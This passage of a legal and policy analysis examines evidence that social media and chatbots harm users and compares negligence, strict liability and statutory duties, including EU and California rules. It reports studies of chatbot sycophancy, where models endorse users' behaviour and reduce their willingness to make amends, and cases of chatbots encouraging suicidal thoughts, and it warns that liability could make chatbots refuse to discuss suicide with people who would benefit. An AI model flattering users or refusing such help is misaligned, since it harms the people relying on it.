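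Deactivating Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Averaged across both platforms, the improvement is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For women aged 18 to 24, deactivating Instagram improved the index by 0.111. This fits the plaintiffs' account of who is most at risk, but the researchers had not planned the comparison. The Facebook results fit that account poorly, because people over 35 benefited more than younger users.

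This experiment varied whether people used the apps, not how the apps worked. It still provides a little evidence about the products, because people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps rather than offline. Any improvement therefore came from replacing Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, which suggests that something about Instagram itself was worse. That could as easily be its content, such as pictures of other people's holidays, as its design, such as infinite scroll.

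Smaller trials have found larger effects on depression. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. After adjustment for unpublished results, cutting back on social media or abstaining reduced symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). Participants in such trials know they have cut back or abstained and may expect to feel better. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by making everyone leave for at least a week, which may partly explain their smaller result.

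Another review, described in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, found that abstaining had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. The two reviews measured different things, so both could be right. A break might ease depression a little without making people more enthusiastic or more satisfied with their lives.

Results differed widely between people in a one-week study of reduced social media use, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Those with more serious depression improved most, and the psychiatrist John Torous, who co-wrote the study, said that "the variance was just so tremendous", according to HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*. The more depressed participants look like the vulnerable group in the invented example. But the study wasn't randomised, and people who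 feel unusually bad when a study begins tend to feel better a week later whatever they do.

Most of the evidence on children is correlational. In *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) analysed a survey of more than 270,000 teenagers aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours rose. But unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time online. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and found errors in unpredictable directions, so reducing such figures by a fixed amount would not correct them.

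The World Happiness Report (2026) adds that, across the same 47 countries, a stronger sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as that associated with lighter social media use. This comparison should matter to a government deciding where to spend money, but it is much less relevant in court, where a company can be liable for a harm even if other causes contributed more.

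### Meta's internal studies

In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test the effect of leaving Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story based on unredacted filings by school districts that are suing Meta. The filings allege that Meta called off further work and attributed the negative results to the "existing media narrative" about the company, while a staff member insisted privately that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports Meta's reply that it stopped the study because its methods were flawed.

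Meta's objection has some basis. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it because they expect to. But Meta could have addressed this by running a better study, and in the autumn of the same year it was helping to run one, the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. It later found an effect in the same direction.

The published descriptions of Mercury give the direction of its results but not their size, so it adds little to what the larger experiment shows about how much harm Facebook does. Mercury also varied only people's use of Facebook, not its design. It is mainly useful to plaintiffs as evidence of what Meta knew and when.

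Project Daisy changed the design of Facebook and Instagram by hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. The platforms introduced it in November 2019 to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based on internal documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's staff had seen no change in overall measures of well-being. That counts against the claim that visible like counts harm the average user, though an average could hide harm to a vulnerable minority here too.

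The feed cases need tests like Daisy but mostly lack them. The published experiments on ranking mainly measured political attitudes. Kuhl tried to fill the gap by reasoning that if researchers find harm without looking at any particular kind of content, this "tends to suggest" that universal design features caused it. Her inference is weak because someone who deactivates Instagram loses the infinite scroll and the pictures at once, and a researcher who didn't record what people saw can't tell which of the two mattered.

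Gary Goldfield, one of the plaintiffs' experts, offered more direct support for a mechanism. He cited brain-imaging research in which teenagers who frequently checked social media went on to show stronger responses in reward-related areas when they anticipated likes. He also applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal, including its strength, its consistency and whether more exposure brings more harm. The defendants complained that he had lumped all the platforms and all the illnesses together. Kuhl was entitled to let jurors hear him anyway, but the complaint gives them good reason to want more evidence before they blame one platform for one illness.

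### What experiments show about chatbots

Researchers can change a chatbot's behaviour with a few lines of instructions, so the experiments on chatbots come much closer to testing a design.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, or to one that didn't. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points further "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people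 imagined being in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply.

A plaintiff needs this kind of comparison because it tests a design against a feasible alternative on the same user problem. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer that relied on ratings would have chosen the more harmful design. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system made no significant difference to their judgments, which suggests that a label would not protect users.

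But feeling more certain about a quarrel is very different from having a delusion. After a single conversation, participants reported what they intended to do, not what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. No ethics board would approve an experiment that tried to make suicidal people worse, so evidence on the most serious harms will probably have to come from case records and comparisons between versions of a model.

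In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, time spent with other people on a scale of 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use on scales of 1 to 5.

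The differences between designs were tiny. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower on loneliness than those using text, and 0.11 points lower on dependence. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with open-ended ones. Even these figures are less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the design itself affected. People with the engaging voice talked for about six minutes a day, compared with four for text, so adjusting for that difference means the groups being compared are no longer randomly matched.

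The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. It also wasn't one of the questions the researchers registered in advance, which were about voice and topic, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

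By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely than a control group when measured just after the conversation. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether a chatbot that comforts someone for an evening could still leave them more isolated after a year.

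### Is social media addiction a real diagnosis?

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder, lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study and has no entry for social media addiction. Psychologists disagree about whether the manual should include one.

The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi summarises both sides of the debate over social media addiction in a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Defenders of the diagnosis point out that some people lose control of their use, feel something like withdrawal when they stop, and carry on despite the harm. Critics reply that the evidence of true dependency in the brain is weak, that researchers rely on people's own reports, and that many heavy users are not seriously impaired unless they already had other problems.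 Nesi thinks "addiction" is the wrong word for everyone except perhaps the small number of people who can't stop even though their use is badly damaging their lives.

A psychologist who testified against Meta in Tennessee in August 2026 went further, saying it was well accepted in his field that social media use can cause behaviour that looks like addiction. He also said social media was a challenging presence in the lives of 15% to 20% of his patients, according to Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*. But people who see a psychologist are not typical of users, and a "challenging presence" can include problems much milder than addiction.

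Nesi's view weakens the claim that Instagram addicts children in general. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, treats it as undermining the verdicts, but K.G.M.'s jurors had to decide about one young woman, and a condition that affects few people can affect the person who sues. Nesi herself argues that reserving the word "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

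A plaintiff can also win without a diagnosis of addiction, because depression and lost sleep are injuries whatever the behaviour that led to them is called. Addiction helps her case mainly because it explains why anyone would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience, a question Zuckerberg raised.

### From the average user to one plaintiff

Evidence about a plaintiff's life is most persuasive when it shows that her symptoms began after she started using the app, eased when she stopped and returned when she resumed. K.G.M. could offer only part of that, because she started using YouTube at 6 and her family troubles began even earlier. Jurors therefore could not compare her adolescence on the apps with a healthy period of adolescence without them.

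Defendants may argue that something else caused the injury. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault. She was right, because jurors cannot judge how much an app contributed if they hear about no other possible cause. But her decision also means that a young person who sues may have to discuss past trauma in public, and some will settle to avoid that.

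It is less clear who may testify about the cause. Meta and its co-defendants argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. Kuhl had already noted that jurors may award damages for emotional distress without expert evidence, and she asked where the line falls between a distressed person who sees a doctor and one who doesn't. She also raised the litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, in which a court would not let patients testify that the drug had caused their diabetes (Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*). Patients can't feel what caused their diabetes, but a teenager knows that she lay awake waiting for notifications, though she may be wrong about whether this made her depressed.

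Chatbot plaintiffs usually have a better record of what happened, because a transcript shows what the user wrote, what the model replied and what the user wrote next. An expert could give the same messages to a safer model and show the jury its replies. But this can't show how the user would have responded to those replies, and a person who was already in despair might have died even after a better one.

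### Which links are well supported?

| Claimed link | Best evidence | Did researchers vary the design? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Facebook slightly worsens adults' mood | Allcott and colleagues: 0.060 standard deviations | No, only use | Good |
| Using less social media eases depression | May and colleagues: 0.25 standard deviations | No, only use | Moderate |
| Instagram worsens young women's mood | Allcott and colleagues: 0.111 standard deviations in an unplanned comparison | No, only use | Suggestive |
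| Autoplay, infinite scroll or notifications cause depression in children | Correlations, brain imaging and experts' inferences | No | Weak |
| Sycophantic advice makes people surer that they are right | Cheng and colleagues: 1.03 points out of 7 | Yes | Good, for short-term effects |
| Heavy chatbot use causes loneliness | Fang and colleagues: a correlation | No, and participants chose how much to use it | Weak |
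| Sycophancy causes delusions or suicide | Transcripts and individual cases | No | Plausible but untested |

The rating for autoplay and similar features is weak because of a lack of published experiments, not because experiments found no harm. Platforms can run randomised tests of their own features, but outsiders mostly can't. Since plaintiffs have to prove causation, the lack of such tests favours the platforms. Plaintiffs can partly make up for this by demanding internal research, which is how the public learned about Project Mercury.

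## Would strict liability or specific duties work better than negligence?

A plaintiff who cannot show that a design caused her illness loses, even if the design was careless. Legislators can change what she has to prove, or tell companies what to do before anyone is hurt. The EU is trying both, and California has imposed some specific duties on chatbot companies.

### One chatbot under three rules

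Suppose a company offers a million people a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend. (All figures are invented.) Without safeguards, it seriously injures 100 users a year, and each injury costs the victim $1 million. For $20 million, the company can test the chatbot in long conversations and train it to respond better as signs of a crisis accumulate, which prevents 60 of the injuries. For another $50 million, staff can review every worrying conversation, which prevents 20 more.

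Reasonable care requires the training, which prevents $60 million of loss, but not the staff review, which costs $50 million and prevents only $20 million. A company that takes reasonable care therefore still injures 40 people a year, who lose $40 million in total.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What the developer is led to do | Who bears the remaining $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, causation and injury | Take the precautions a court would expect | The victims |
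| Strict liability for any injury the chatbot causes | Causation and injury | Take every precaution that costs less than it saves, and reconsider whether to offer the chatbot at all | The developer, and its customers through higher prices |
| Strict liability for defects | A defect, causation and injury | Make the chatbot as safe as the law says people can expect | The victims, unless a court finds the chatbot defective |
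| Statutory duty | A breach of the duty, causation and injury, if the statute lets victims sue | Do what the statute lists | The victims, if the developer complied |

Under full strict liability, the company would still buy the training and skip the staff review, because paying for 20 injuries is cheaper than preventing them. The main difference is that the 40 victims would get compensation. Strict *product* liability is often narrower because it requires a defect, and a chatbot can injure someone without being defective.

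A statutory duty is the most predictable rule for the company, but it works well only if legislators choose the right precaution. If they require a pop-up reminder instead of the training, the company could comply and still injure nearly 100 people.

Lawsuits under any of these rules work badly if few victims can prove causation. If only one in four can, then under strict liability the training would save the company $15 million in damages but cost $20 million, so skipping it would be cheaper. Negligence has much the same weakness. The best argument for a statutory duty here is that a regulator could fine the company for skipping the training without having to identify the people it would have saved.

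### Weil's case for stricter liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that negligence focuses too narrowly on whether a developer failed to take a particular precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, a plaintiff may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken, even though the developer could have waited or released something less dangerous. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whatever precautions it took, so it has a reason to consider those options too.

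Suppose the chatbot company could fund a $2 million research project with a one in four chance of finding a way to halve the 40 remaining injuries. The project would save $5 million a year on average, so a company that pays for every injury would fund it. A company liable only for negligence has little reason to, unless a court is likely to notice that it hadn't done the research.

Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a system causes a $10 million accident, and releasing it also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, but the disaster itself would bankrupt the developer and might leave no court to hold it liable. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages in the smaller case to reflect the larger risk, even if nobody had been malicious or reckless. He would also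 require developers to carry liability insurance. Punitive damages of this kind are hardly necessary for companion chatbots, since a large company can pay for the injuries its chatbot causes.

Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Companion chatbots would be hard to fit into that category. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, such an activity must be highly dangerous even when everyone takes care, and must not be in common use. The Restatement's commentary counts electricity supply as common because it reaches most buildings, even if only one company provides it. By that reasoning, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is in common use. Legislators could still impose strict liability, but courts would have difficulty doing so without legislation.

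### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has chosen strict liability for defects. Member states must apply the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. An existing chatbot can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially, for example by altering its performance in a way the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee and making it more dangerous. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering might qualify.

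The directive settles the question OpenAI is disputing in California, whether ChatGPT is a service. Under the directive, software is a product even if customers use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. But "information" is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. Developers will probably argue that a chatbot's replies are information too.

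That defence should be weaker for a chatbot, because the developer supplies the software that composes the advice. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court could therefore treat a tendency to encourage users' suicidal thoughts as a fault in the software, though it might not treat a single factual error that way.

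Under the directive, victims can claim for psychological injury if it is medically recognised. The preamble defines this as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Depression could qualify, but feeling lonelier or more dependent on a chatbot probably would not. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so the directive would not help a job applicant whom a biased model rejects.

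A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including how children are likely to behave, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. A company also cannot avoid liability through its terms of use. But a safer version released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a European plaintiff could not rely solely on OpenAI's decision to restore the older GPT-4o.

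The rules on evidence may help victims more than the lack of a fault requirement does. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

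A further presumption helps claimants who, even after disclosure, would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation because the technology is complex. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. These claimants need only show that the defect or causal link is likely, which makes proof meaningfully easier in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. The presumption would help much less with infinite scroll, because a claimant still needs some evidence that the feature is a likely cause of depression, and the published research provides little. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

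The directive leaves victims to bear some unavoidable harm. A company is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The test also covers knowledge that becomes available while the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its chatbot probably has to keep up with new research after release. A developer could hardly use this defence for sycophancy now.

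### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

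The product liability directive will cover a chatbot that injures someone much as it covers a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, so the Green member Kim van Sparrentak's comparison of AI to such a charger does not show that a new law is needed. The case for another law is stronger for discrimination and financial loss, which the directive leaves out. The AI Act regulates what companies do but does not give people who are harmed a claim for compensation, so it does not fill that gap.

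### Addictive design and the Digital Services Act

Europe regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

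The Commission suggested switching off infinite scroll after a while, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for a turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion, compared with the $6 million that the K.G.M. jury awarded against Meta and YouTube together.

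In July the Commission told Meta to dismantle "addictive" features of Facebook and Instagram (Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026)). On 6 November it went further and challenged TikTok's engagement-based ranking itself, which officials described as a first for EU regulators. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, concentrating on ones that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They concluded that repeatedly showing users videos about dieting or sadness could do harm even if each video looked harmless.

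The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. This has some support, since the feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' stated preferences was less angry. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides.

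These cases closely resemble negligence claims, because the Commission asks whether a platform took "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against a risk. But it does not have to prove that TikTok made a particular child ill, and it can demand internal data without waiting for a family to sue. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, concerning Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. He was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Data comparing such a group with other users could show the Commission whether a safeguard works.

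Fines do not compensate the people harmed. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but they have to bring their own claims and prove causation under national law.

### Duties for chatbots and children

A broad duty can be hard to follow. The DSA already requires platforms open to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect them, and in 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what that means (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

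The Commission proposed more specific rules in its KIDS Act, introduced on 17 September 2026. The Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. It would also require companion chatbots open to minors, as well as general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. This is a serious difficulty, since even a four-week trial of ChatGPT found only tiny differences between designs. A rule against specific behaviour, such as pleading with a child not to log off, would be easier to test.

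The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Users would be able to turn off features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). This may do little for people who cannot stop using those features, and the Commission has criticised TikTok for relying on similar tools. The Act is one of two proposals, neither yet law, that *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

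California's statute on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

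Under SB 243, a plaintiff does not have to argue that a careful company would have had a protocol. The statute helps less if the company had a protocol that failed. Adam Raine's case suggests that a chatbot can keep making referrals while a conversation becomes more dangerous. The break reminders also apply only where the operator knows the user's age, which gives a company a reason not to find out. SB 243 leaves other claims available, so a plaintiff could still argue in negligence that a reasonable company would have tested its protocol in long conversations.

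California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it is much weaker than strict liability because they can still dispute causation or blame somebody else. Colorado's broader duty of reasonable care never took effect.

### Could federal law replace the states' rules?

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, settling the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. People could sue developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill therefore combines negligence with strict liability. Neither chamber appeared to have passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January.

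Other federal efforts would weaken state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a legislative proposal to override them, with an exception for child safety. An order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress did not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026. The effect of an override would depend on its wording, since one limited to AI-specific rules could remove duties like SB 243's and leave ordinary negligence claims alone.

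### Innovation, insurance and speech

Strict liability could drive useful products off the market. Suppose the chatbot company earns $30 million a year after paying for the training. Under negligence it keeps that money, but under strict liability it owes $40 million in damages and loses $10 million. It could raise its price by $10 per user, but if too many users would leave, it might close. Closing would be a good result if the chatbot had little benefit. But if users gain $50 million a year beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $80 million against $40 million of harm, and closing makes people worse off overall.

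This is a good reason for caution about strict liability for every injury, but it doesn't justify leaving 40 injured people to bear their losses while everyone else benefits. A legislature could compensate them from a fund that all chatbot companies pay into, although companies would then have less reason to prevent injuries unless the riskier ones paid more.

Insurance could spread the cost, but chatbot injuries are hard to insure because every user talks to the same model. If the 40 injuries occurred independently, the annual number would usually fall between about 28 and 52, and an insurer could set a price. But an update that made the model ten times as dangerous could injure 400 people in a year and cost $400 million. Insurers could respond by capping cover. They could also require testing and slow releases before selling any, which would be useful. They may also refuse to pay legal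 bills over a deliberate design, as Meta's insurers did in *Hartford v. Instagram*. The compulsory insurance Weil proposes would need policies that cover design decisions.

The objection about speech is strongest against strict liability. *Gertz* requires even private plaintiffs to prove some fault. If chatbot output is protected speech, a state could not make OpenAI pay for every defamatory hallucination however careful the company was. Even where the Constitution allows strict liability, a company that must pay whenever a conversation about suicide ends badly may make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, even with people whom talking would have helped.

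Negligence handles conversations with AI systems better than strict liability does, because a jury can accept that a careful company could have let a conversation continue. A narrow statutory duty can also work if it regulates testing and crisis procedures without banning any topic. Strict liability raises fewer speech problems when it applies to features like autoplay than when it applies to conversations.
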